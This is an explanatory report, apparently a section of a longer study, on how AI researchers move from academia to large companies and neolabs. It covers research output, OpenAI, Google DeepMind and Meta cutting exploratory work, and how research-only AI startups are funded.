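### Does publishing well lead people to leave?

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses the online career profiles of about 150,000 computer scientists. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 26% held a tenure-track job (a university post that can become permanent) three years later, and 5% worked for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. Among 2020 graduates, the figures were 15% and 11%.

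People with more AI papers were more likely to join one of the six companies. The companies may look for good researchers, or students who want such jobs may choose to work on AI. To separate these explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers.

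Referees rate each paper from 1 to 10, and editors make the final decision. For papers with scores near the middle, that decision depends partly on luck. When another leading conference had a second editor judge the same papers in 2014, the second editor rejected 60% of the papers the first had accepted. Two authors with equally good papers can therefore get different results.

Miserocchi and colleagues compared accepted and rejected authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in referee scores, age, education and career so far. Acceptance raised the chance of working for one of the six top companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For students and postdocs, the effect reached 9.4 points after three years.

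The match is imperfect because accepted papers still had average scores 0.38 points higher after the reweighting, and recruiters may notice qualities that referees' scores miss. But this is good evidence that a publication causes some researchers to get company jobs.

The coin toss decides which papers get in, but not who takes a job at Google, so it is not evidence of how those jobs affect authors' research. Comparing the later output of accepted and rejected authors would not solve the problem, because acceptance can affect output in other ways. For instance, it may bring new collaborators, and among female students and postdocs it mainly raised the chance of a tenure-track job.

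### A thousand missing papers

To measure the effect on research, Miserocchi and colleagues separately compared researchers who moved to one of the six companies with researchers who moved to tenure-track jobs. Five years later, the company group published 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science than the tenure-track group. Across everyone who moved to the companies, that comes to about 1,050 fewer AI papers and 1,978 fewer papers in other areas a year.

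The five leading conferences described earlier accepted 8,733 papers in 2022. The missing AI papers would equal 12% of that number, and a smaller share of the papers at the 24 AI conferences that Miserocchi and colleagues counted.

The estimate is rough because the researchers who later joined companies were already publishing more AI papers than the others before they moved, and their output was rising faster. The estimate is too high if they were working unusually hard to impress recruiters, since their output would have fallen back anyway, and too low if their output would have kept rising.

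How much research the public loses also depends on who fills the empty university posts, which the estimate of 1,050 ignores. Universities have a limited number of tenure-track posts, so a candidate who joins a company leaves a place for someone else. Suppose the first candidate would write two papers a year in a university and one in a company, while the runner-up would write 1.6 in the university post and none in any other job. If the first candidate takes the post, the public gets two papers a year. If the first candidate joins a company and the runner-up takes the post, the public gets 2.6. The method would count one missing paper, although the total has gone up.

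### Is the later work less novel?

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that the research of people who moved to industry tended to become less novel and have less impact. Young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) reports that, in the study's model, one of the most cited researchers, about five years into a career, was 100 times more likely to leave in the following year than a ten-year veteran with average citations.

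This selection makes the decline harder to interpret. If companies hire researchers just after their best work, those researchers' next papers will usually be less impressive wherever they work. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), an earlier study by Jurowetzki and different co-authors, found that movers had the highest publication totals and citation averages of any group, and suggested that companies might be "cherry picking".

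Miserocchi and colleagues found almost the opposite on impact, at least within AI. Researchers who joined top companies became more likely to produce papers in the most-cited tenth in AI, but less likely in the rest of computer science. They also became about 10 percentage points less likely to produce any paper that was cited. One explanation that fits these findings well is that companies release only their strongest results, mostly in AI, and keep the rest internal.

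Citations are a poor measure of exploration. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares 25 years of papers. It finds that all-company teams were more likely to write highly cited papers and build record-setting models, while all-academic teams were several times more likely to write unconventional papers. These differences remained after adjusting for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. Mixed teams had the most impact, but their work was less novel than that of academic teams.

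This is the best evidence that moving people from universities to companies could make published research less exploratory. But it compares different teams, not the same people before and after a move, and unusual researchers may prefer universities.

### The students they would have taught

A professor who leaves also stops training students. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) found that students at universities that lost AI professors founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professors had tenure, worked on deep learning or came from top universities.

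*The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021) covers 211 professors who took full-time or part-time industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, and 177 startups founded by 363 graduates. The departures did the most harm to students who enrolled after the professors left and so never met them, and they harmed PhD students more than undergraduates.

Professors who kept a part-time university position did more damage to startups than those who left completely. Gofman attributes this to their being distracted from teaching while still occupying a post that the university could otherwise have filled. When a university replaced a departed professor with someone of similar standing, the effect on startups disappeared. This supports the point about missing papers, that the loss depends heavily on the replacement. The finding about part-time positions also matters for policy, since these arrangements look like a sensible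 compromise and are becoming more common. In the Census data, the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside universities rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021.

Founders seem to need much the same knowledge of AI as researchers do, so the fall in startups after professors left suggests that students learned less. This is only indirect evidence about research, since most of these startups probably sold products. If students did learn less, a boom that draws professors out of universities could leave fewer capable founders and researchers for the next boom. Gofman and Jin looked for local shocks that might have caused both the departures and the fall in startups, and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the result.

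### Startups took a small part of the flow

Venture money pays for some of these moves. Nearly 90 professors founded AI startups during the years Gofman and Jin studied, and some have since founded neolabs. But most of the growth in departures was to incumbents, which Akcigit and colleagues define as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Among academics under 40, the share leaving for incumbents each year rose from 2.6% in 2017 to 3.8% in 2021, while the share leaving for all other firms stayed at 2.6%.

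The definition of an incumbent may partly explain the timing of that rise. Google, founded in 1998, would have turned 20 and become an incumbent in 2018. Meta, founded in 2004, was too young to count as one at any point in the data. The "other firms" therefore include at least one very large company, so startups must have received even less than the figures suggest.

Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue in a working paper that dominant firms sometimes employ scarce AI researchers mainly to keep them away from rivals. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch ’Em All* is somewhat sceptical, treating this as the kind of monopoly explanation economists turn to when a business practice puzzles them. If Wu and Qian are right, some of the researchers who moved to companies do less research of any kind, and startups lose the chance to hire them.

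Departures seem to follow the economy. They dropped after the 2008 financial crisis and then more than recovered. But this is only one episode, and it was a general recession, so we can't separate the effect of venture funding from the effects of everything else that fell at the same time.

The Census data end in 2021, when US venture funding peaked, so they miss both the slump that followed and the boom of 2026. The newest PhD placement figures cover 2020 graduates as of 2023. Evidence from the current boom is mostly anecdotal. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, but that person had co-founded a startup, so the offer shows an incumbent recruiting from a startup, not a university. Parekh's *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers* quotes a press report that compares Harvard's doctoral stipend of $4,205 a month with company salaries that "can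 easily start at $1 million". The Census figures for typical pay suggest that very few graduates received such offers.

One series, Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, does run to 2025. It shows company researchers on only a small minority of AI articles, but Miserocchi and colleagues put the share of AI papers with an industry author at over 45% at academic computer science conferences. Companies evidently concentrate on the most prestigious places to publish, so their share of papers there overstates their share of the field as a whole.

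### Could movers be exploring more?

Many researchers say they leave academia because companies have the computing power they need. Suppose testing an idea takes $2 million of computing. A professor with a budget of $50,000 a year writes two papers on smaller questions instead. At a company, the same person runs the test, learns that the idea fails, and publishes nothing. The researcher's paper count falls from two to zero, even though they have moved from safe work to exploratory work.

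Language research offers some support for this. The transformer came from Google. When researchers moved to top companies, their published output fell less in language processing than in other parts of AI. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that companies have an advantage in this area because training large language models takes computing power and data that universities can't match.

Secrecy probably explains much of the fall in papers. But papers outside AI fell considerably more, proportionally, than AI papers, which secrecy alone wouldn't explain unless companies were more secretive about work outside AI. Researchers who move therefore seem to publish less and also shift toward AI, the subject their employers sell. Their work may still be exploratory, since an AI company can fund wild ideas about AI, but they are less likely to keep working on security, robotics or databases, which were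 among the areas with the largest losses.

One reason for companies to let their staff publish is that researchers like it. Schneier on Security cites studies in which industry jobs that allowed publication attracted people at salaries about 20% lower than jobs that prohibited it. A company short of money might well allow publication to save on salaries. In a boom, it can more easily afford to pay more and keep its results private, so published research could suffer even if the researchers were as free to explore as before.

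## What has happened to exploratory research inside the large AI companies?

Since 2023, OpenAI, Google and Meta have each reorganised their research around their main language models, and they announced or confirmed most of these changes themselves. It is much less clear how much exploratory research disappeared, because the companies publish no figures for it and much of the testimony comes from former employees.

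Google and Meta pay for research mainly out of advertising profits, while OpenAI relies on investors, including venture funds. The three companies' histories show what changed and when, but can't establish the cause.

### The older decline of corporate science

Large companies began to retreat from science decades before the AI boom. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found that publications by company scientists declined in a range of industries from 1980 to 2006. The value attributable to a company's research also fell, while the value attributable to its patents held steady. Companies still wanted inventions based on science but were less willing to do the science themselves.

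*The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2020), by Arora, Belenzon and two co-authors, describes how much science companies once did. In the 1960s the chemical company DuPont published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. Research fell from about 30% of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. Universities and startups took over much of the early work.

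Competition may explain part of the retreat from exploratory research. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined 800,000 company publications and the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when their own inventions used it, and less when their rivals' inventions did. The study covers many industries, so AI companies may respond differently, but Google's experience with the transformer shows why they might respond the same way. OpenAI built its language models on Google's design, and by 2023 ChatGPT threatened Google's search business.

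In the older pattern, DuPont and others cut back on science, whereas AI companies hired scientists in great numbers and then changed what many of them worked on or could publish. Universities also can't easily take over the work this time, because the largest experiments cost too much.

### OpenAI's move from donations to investment

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit and said its research would be "free from financial obligations" (OpenAI, 2015). In a letter to staff published a decade later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled that in the early days they had not contemplated "products" or "a business model" (OpenAI, 2025).

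The cost of computing ended that arrangement. OpenAI (2019) set up a for-profit arm because it expected to need billions of dollars. Its first investors, including the venture firm Khosla Ventures, could earn up to 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would keep anything beyond that. This limit was generous, at about twice what the one big winner had to return in the earlier venture fund example.

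| Date | Legal form | Outside money | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Nonprofit | $1 billion in pledged donations | Research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| March 2019 | For-profit arm with capped returns | First investors, then $1 billion from Microsoft | New technologies, "not commercial products" |
| December 2024 | The same, with plans to change it | A $6.6 billion venture round | To become "an enduring company" |
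| October 2025 | Public benefit corporation with ordinary shares | Microsoft holds about 27%, the nonprofit 26%, staff and other investors 47% | To advance the mission and commercial success together |

*OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reported Microsoft's investment, and Fortune (2024) called the 2024 round the largest in venture history. The 2025 shareholding figures come from OpenAI's *Our structure*.

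OpenAI started selling access to its language models in June 2020, fifteen months after saying that it was not working on commercial products. Its shift to products was gradual. Even ChatGPT began as a research preview in 2022, more than three years after the company took its first outside investment.

OpenAI also grew more secretive. In an early description of its mission, it promised not to "keep information private for private benefit". The programmer Simon Willison, who compared OpenAI's mission statements year by year, found that in 2018 it dropped a line about openly sharing its plans. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

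### What OpenAI cut in 2026

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees to pause all "side quests" and focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The following week OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator.

Sora was both a product and a research programme. The app let people put themselves into short videos, and its downloads had fallen 45% by January. In Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), OpenAI said the research team would continue to work on "world simulation", which means modelling how physical objects behave, so that robots could use the results. Closing an unprofitable app is therefore weak evidence of a retreat from exploratory research.

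In April OpenAI dissolved OpenAI for Science, a group that used AI to speed up scientific research. Its head, Kevin Weil, and the leader of Sora, Bill Peebles, left. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI described the change as moving the group's work into its model, product and infrastructure teams. The group's research tool, Prism, went to the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

In November, OpenAI also disbanded its robotics team. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the team's researchers joined the main research team, while the hardware staff joined the product division. At the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers had expected to control robots with models like Sora, but they then found that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra could do some of the work directly.

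If that account is right, OpenAI acted on what exploratory research had found. But it also had financial reasons to simplify, since it had a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in a single quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing.

OpenAI closed an earlier robotics team in 2020. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later explained that robot data were scarce and that other methods offered a more efficient path to human-level AI. The company put its effort into language models instead, which led to ChatGPT. Ending an exploratory project can be a good research decision, although nobody knows what the robotics team would have found with two more years.

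The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October that OpenAI was in talks to revive Sora. A startup that Peebles had co-founded would buy the model, and OpenAI would receive shares in the startup, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026).

### What OpenAI's researchers describe

Ten current and former OpenAI employees told the *Financial Times* that the company had shifted resources from experiments to the language models behind ChatGPT (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, The Irish Times, 2026). Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that researchers working on other kinds of model often got none, or too few to test an idea.

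Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January after seven years. Tworek wanted to study continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to Tworek said that the company's leaders refused requests for more staff and computing power. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reportedly disagreed with the approach and thought the existing design was more promising.

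This dispute is about science as well as money. Pachocki may have been right, and a company that funded every senior researcher's favourite idea would waste a lot. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for a different reason, suggesting that it was moving from impartial research toward work that promoted the company.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was neglecting exploratory work, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of its computing and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" under way. Neither Chen's account nor that of people whose projects lost out is neutral, since they may overrate those projects and an executive has reason to defend the company.

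Altman has also conceded that OpenAI's core research suffered. In an interview quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), he said the company had fallen behind on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. On that view, the side projects were taking resources away from research.

### Google DeepMind

Google had two leading AI laboratories: Google Brain, which it started in 2011, and DeepMind, which it bought in 2014. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged them under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Their first big joint project became the Gemini family of language models.

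The merger ended some duplication, since both laboratories had been building large language models. It also replaced two research leaderships with one. When two groups choose projects separately, an idea that one rejects may survive in the other. Google gained speed but lost some of that independence, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Seven current and former researchers described stricter vetting and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Google DeepMind replied that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

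Google DeepMind has also become more restrictive with its protein research. In 2021, DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind and its sister drug company, Isomorphic Labs, published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without the code. Scientists protested, and six months later Google DeepMind released the code for academic use only.

If a company holds back its work on language models and releases the rest, its published papers will look more varied than its actual research.

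### Meta

Meta's research group, FAIR, opened in 2013 under Yann LeCun and built its reputation on publishing its work and giving away its software. In the summer of 2025, Meta put FAIR into a new division, Superintelligence Labs, alongside TBD Lab, a small group that built Meta's most advanced language models. Meta was recruiting for TBD Lab at the same time, with some very large pay offers.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. FAIR and the product and infrastructure groups lost staff, but TBD Lab did not. Alexandr Wang, the division's head, told employees that smaller teams would make decisions faster. Because the cuts covered several groups, the total doesn't show how many exploratory researchers lost their jobs. The same month, The Information reported that Meta had added another review before FAIR's researchers could publish.

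FAIR survived the cuts, but as one part of a division whose main task was to build competitive models. LeCun, who had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, announced in November 2025 that he would leave. He then founded AMI Labs. TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026) lists it among several startups founded by former researchers at the large companies.

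Meta made these cuts while spending heavily on data centres and on researchers for its main models, so it was moving resources within a growing budget.

### Why a boom can make exploration expensive

AI companies can squeeze exploratory research even when they have more money than ever, because a boom makes each chip more valuable for other uses. OpenAI cut its side projects in the same year that it raised vast sums. Like all the leading AI companies, it was short of computing power.

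Suppose an exploratory project needs 1,000 chips for a year, or 8.76 million chip-hours. If the company could otherwise earn $2 an hour from each chip, the project costs it $17.5 million in lost sales. If customer demand raises that to $6 an hour, the same project costs $52.6 million. More cash helps only if the company can quickly buy more chips.

This is the reverse of the argument that listed companies explore more in recessions. It suggests that a spending boom could reduce exploratory research in companies with successful products while venture money pays for more of it in new companies. The histories of OpenAI and Meta fit this explanation, but they also fit simpler ones, such as fear of a rival with a better chatbot.

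Steady progress in one research direction also makes the alternatives look worse. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Alex Kantrowitz that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year". Few managers would move computing power from a method that keeps improving to one that might fail.

Investors may not object to OpenAI's cuts to exploratory research. Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher now at the venture firm Leonis Capital, told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's advantage had moved from research to its users' habits. An investor who believes that has little reason to press for exploratory work. But this is one investor's opinion, and there is no evidence that OpenAI's shareholders asked for the cuts.

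### Two proofs with no customers

OpenAI has also produced research that it can't sell. In September 2026 it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

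In October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another prize problem, as Kagan-Kans explains in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

Both projects meet much of the definition of exploratory research. Nobody knew whether AI agents could settle these questions, or what the Navier–Stokes answer would be. Neither theorem improves anything that OpenAI sells. But the goals were unusually clear for exploratory work, since mathematicians had stated the problems precisely and a computer could check the Navier–Stokes proof.

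The proofs are also good advertising for AI agents, which OpenAI sells. A famous problem attracts far more attention than an obscure one of equal difficulty. Chen described the company's long-term goal as an "automated researcher", and solving hard problems is an obvious way to test one. So the projects were probably both exploratory research and product demonstrations.

Such a demonstration may be cheap. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours. At an invented price of $10 per agent-hour, that would cost $8.8 million, not counting the years spent developing the agents. Quartz, citing TechCrunch, put the cost of running Sora at about $1 million a day, so the proof would have cost about as much as running Sora for nine days.

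The proofs do not answer Tworek's complaint. Tworek wanted to change how models learn, whereas the proofs tested the limits of AI agents, presumably built on language models. A company can be adventurous in mathematics while backing a single approach to AI. It may also depend on exploratory work done elsewhere. According to Douglas, Gross and colleagues in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

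The proofs show that a company can continue a kind of research after closing the group that did it. OpenAI dissolved its science group in April and published both within seven months, though it is unclear whether any of the group's members worked on them.

### What the companies don't publish

No company publishes how it divides its computing power or staff time between exploratory and product research. Alphabet and Meta report research totals that don't separate the two.

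Outside estimates of the cost of even a single product vary widely. One estimate put Sora's cost at $1 million a day, while Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate of $15 million a day. Over a year, those figures would equal about 3% and 42% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion.

Without a breakdown of how OpenAI uses its computing power, Chen and the critics could both be right. Suppose OpenAI used 40% of it to serve customers, 50% for research on its next language models, and 10% for all other research. Research would take most of the computing power, as Chen said, but researchers working on anything other than language models would share only a tenth of it. Even these figures would not show how much of the research was exploratory, because some of the work on language models would be exploratory too.

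The applications for computing credits would be more revealing. Someone with access to them could count each year's requests for projects outside the main models, and how many of those projects received enough computing power to show whether the idea worked.

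## Do research-only startups give exploratory work a new home?

Neolabs have given some exploratory AI research a new home, but they have not yet been through a funding downturn. The venture firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs, which had raised over $40 billion by about mid-2026. Its figures imply that they raised roughly $37 billion of this in the latest year.

Radical has reason to be enthusiastic because it owns shares in several neolabs and later co-led a $1.2 billion round for another, Discovery Loop. The total also depends on how "neolab" is defined, and Radical attributes only $15 billion to those that pursue general intelligence.

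### How a neolab raises money

An ordinary startup raises a few million dollars to test an idea and comes back for more if the test goes well, but a neolab can raise more than a hundred times as much before it has tested anything. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with three other Google researchers. In December, *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion in its first round, or about $28 million for each of its 43 people.

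Computing typically accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending, according to Radical. Many labs sign long-term deals with chip suppliers or cloud companies. Radical argues that guaranteed computing capacity is now harder to get than money.

*The Virgin Unicorns*, by the computer scientist Etzioni, lists twelve AI labs that were each worth more than $1 billion but had no product on general sale by spring 2026. The median lab had raised about $1.1 billion. Together they had raised about $30 billion, but more than half went to Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded. Venture funds rarely pay for such large rounds alone. Ten to twenty investors typically shared each round, including banks, sovereign wealth funds and large companies. Nvidia, whose chips many of these labs need, had invested in nine of the twelve.

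Etzioni also calculates that if eleven of the twelve labs fail, the survivor has to be worth about $1.3 trillion for investors to make ten times their money, or about $380 billion for them to triple it. Needing a company that large gives investors a good reason to back bold research, but also to avoid any field, however interesting, that could never support one.

### Eight neolabs

Several sources confirm the largest sums in the table. A Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026) also reported Discovery Loop's total. The figure for Thinking Machines comes from *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Those for Safe Superintelligence and Periodic Labs come from Clark's *Wall Street Journal* report, which Low reproduced. Etzioni gives the figures for AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, and TechCentral.ie gives the same sum for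 Ineffable. The other two come from *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) and *估值68亿！前Anthropic员工拿下融资，英伟达投了* (智东西, 2026).

| Lab | Founders | Money raised | Research bet | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever, Gross, Levy | $3bn, 2024–25 | Safe superintelligence, by undisclosed methods | None by spring 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | Murati, Schulman, Zoph, Weng, Tulloch, Metz | $2bn, July 2025 | AI that people can adapt and work with | Tinker, Inkling models |
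| Periodic Labs | Former OpenAI and DeepMind staff | $300m, September 2025 | Automated scientific laboratories | None reported |
| AMI Labs | LeCun, LeBrun | $1.03bn, by spring 2026 | Models of how the physical world behaves | None by spring 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Silver, Czarnecki, Espeholt, Oh | $1.1bn, by April 2026 | Learning from experience instead of human data | None by spring 2026 |
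| Mirendil | Neyshabur, Mehta, Salehian, Rezaei | $200m, June 2026 | Self-improving AI for researchers | Planned within months |
| Noeri | Choi, Guestrin | $110m, November 2026 | AI that keeps improving on the job | Systems for companies |
| Discovery Loop | Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals, Le | $1.2bn, December 2026 | Automated improvement of AI systems | Early results shared with a few companies |

Safe Superintelligence is the purest example of a research-only startup. Sutskever once said that it might release nothing until it had made a fundamental breakthrough in safety, though Kahn and Goldman report that some listeners thought later remarks hinted at an earlier release. Noeri is furthest from that model. It adjusts the instructions, tools and models a customer uses for a task, and a person approves each change. This work is at least partly product research, although Noeri also wants its AI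 to form scientific hypotheses and run experiments.

### How different are their bets?

Etzioni observes that all twelve labs argue, in one form or another, that making language models bigger will not be enough. Radical sorts neolabs into six kinds of bet:

- World models predict the next state of an environment, such as a room a robot is moving through, instead of the next piece of text.
- Reinforcement learning labs expect AI to make discoveries by trial and error in simulations.
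- Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after its initial training.
- Diffusion models refine a whole block of text at once.
- Energy-based models score complete answers against a set of constraints and search for the best one.
- Self-improvement means that AI systems propose and test changes to themselves.

Continual learning offers some of the best evidence that neolabs support work incumbents neglect. Jerry Tworek reportedly could not get enough staff and computing power to pursue it at OpenAI, while Radical lists Core Automation and Adaption Labs as neolabs built around it. Similarly, LeCun founded AMI Labs after Meta moved resources toward its main language models.

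Other bets are much closer to what the incumbents do. OpenAI wants to build an automated researcher, which sounds a lot like self-improvement, and DeepMind used reinforcement learning for its best-known game-playing systems. A neolab may pursue a different version of either idea, but the label alone doesn't show whether it does.

The labs also overlap. Discovery Loop, Mirendil, Noeri, Inherent and Recursive Superintelligence all work on some kind of self-improvement. (The similarly named Ricursive Intelligence develops AI for designing chips.) 24/7 Wall St.'s *Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products* (2026) warned early that several neolabs could target the same market. Their methods may still differ enough to justify the duplication. Discovery Loop's agents have run more than 5,000 automated attempts to improve its models and infrastructure, whereas Mirendil plans tools that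 help scientists build their own specialised models.

Radical's categories are rather loose. It puts Flapping Airplanes under energy-based models, while Clark reported the company's early interest in training with less data. It puts Reflection AI under reinforcement learning, while Clark described its goal as an open-source model. Both descriptions of each company may be accurate, but the six categories should not be treated as six separate research programmes.

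The founders' slogans vary more than their backgrounds do. More than 40 neolab founders came from DeepMind, more than from the other three leading AI companies combined. People who learned to do research in the same place may share assumptions about which problems matter, even if they disagree about the solution.

Some of the neolabs' work would also have happened anyway. If a researcher leaves Google to pursue an idea that Google would have funded, the work has only moved to another company. A neolab more clearly adds research when the founders' old employer had refused to support the work, or when outsiders would not have cooperated with that employer. TechCentral.ie reports that Ricursive's founders expected chipmakers to trust a neutral partner more than a competitor such as Google. For most neolabs, nobody outside the founders' old companies can tell which case applies.

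### What a large first round protects

Financing risk, the danger that a healthy startup cannot raise its next round, matters less to a lab with years of money in the bank. But how long the money lasts depends on how fast the lab's computing bill grows. At $100 million a year, $1.2 billion lasts twelve years. If spending starts at $100 million and triples every year, the money runs out just before the end of the third year.

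A lab that tests many ideas on a small scale could get through a long funding downturn, while one that scales up its first promising result could not. Long-term computing contracts may put the second lab at even greater risk, because it can't easily cut spending it has already committed to.

This protection hurts investors, who give up their option to stop. Suppose a lab needs $250 million to test an idea that has a 10% chance of working, and another $750 million to develop it. If investors pay the full $1 billion at once and the lab spends it all on that idea, success must be worth $10 billion for the investors to break even. That falls to $3.25 billion if they release the $750 million only after a successful test.

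Biotech investors often work in the second way. Etzioni points out that they release money in instalments tied to specific scientific results, while neolab investors pay out one large round based on the founders' CVs. High failure rates don't necessarily ruin investors as a group. Etzioni cites a study of 319 biotech companies that went public between 1997 and 2016. More than half failed, but together the 319 companies created over $100 billion in net value for shareholders.

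Investors in some neolab rounds also release their money in stages, according to the *Financial Times*'s Lex column. A lab with such an agreement may have much less cash than its announcement suggests, and there is some risk that it won't receive the rest.

A single payment lets a lab continue exploratory research after its first idea fails, an advantage that the investors' calculation leaves out. The lab in the example would still have $750 million and could test three more ideas of the same kind. Being able to test four ideas instead of one raises its chance of finding at least one that works from 10% to 34%, though the lab may then need new investors to develop that idea. Under the staged contract, the money would have stopped after the first failure.

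Instalments also require someone to define success in advance. This is feasible for a drug trial, but much harder for research whose result nobody can specify. A contract might instead use something easy to measure, such as a benchmark score or a first customer, and the lab would then have a strong reason to work toward that.

Investors who have paid up front can still influence a lab, because it will probably want more money later. The financial news site HedgeCo notes in *Accel Leads a $277 Million Seed Round for Marlowe* (2026) that very large first rounds raise expectations for the next one. A lab that raised money at a $5 billion valuation has to convince new investors that it is worth more, or accept a lower valuation, which few founders want to do.

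### The case of Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines lost much of its founding team even though it had about as much protection from investors as a young company can get. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started it in February 2025 with a group including five other co-founders, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. In July it raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, in what was then Silicon Valley's largest first round. Future Nexus reports that Murati's board vote equaled all the others combined plus one, so the investors could not outvote her.

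The first product, Tinker, followed in October. It lets researchers and developers fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further for a particular task) without managing the chips themselves.

Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta around the same time. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI along with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* notes that the company lost three of its six co-founders within four months.

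Pay was probably the main reason for the departures. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff told Kahn and Goldman that they "have more to do with money than otherwise". Incumbents could offer more cash, as well as shares that employees could sell much sooner. Kahn and Goldman also suggest that neolabs may struggle to get enough chips, although neolabs don't need to reserve any for customers.

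The lack of a clear product plan had frustrated some employees, though the same researcher said the company had since dealt with this. The three researchers who returned to OpenAI joined its applications business under Fidji Simo, not the research division. Kahn and Goldman see this as a possible sign that the researchers wanted to do more applied work. If so, they did not leave to get more freedom to explore.

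Here the staff left during a hot market, whereas accounts of financing risk usually concern investors leaving. A boom that gives a neolab money also gives its competitors the means to hire away its staff. Clark reports that such losses have made investors question founders more closely about their motives. Flapping Airplanes has tried to avoid the problem by hiring newcomers instead of famous researchers, choosing people who would otherwise have started a doctorate or joined a trading firm.

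A cold market could make it easier for neolabs to keep their staff, because incumbents might offer less. Whether that outweighs the difficulty of raising money probably depends on how much cash a lab already has.

Thinking Machines moved further into products after the departures. In March it agreed to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's computing systems, and Nvidia invested an undisclosed amount in the company. In July Thinking Machines released its first general model, which customers can fine-tune on Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the model as a transformer with 975 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. A smaller second-generation model followed on 5 November, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*.

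Inkling uses the same basic design as the incumbents' language models, so it hardly seems a bet on a neglected direction. The company publishes research and has previewed a system for working interactively with people. But sixteen months after its first funding round, it looked more like an AI company with products and a research programme than a purely exploratory lab.

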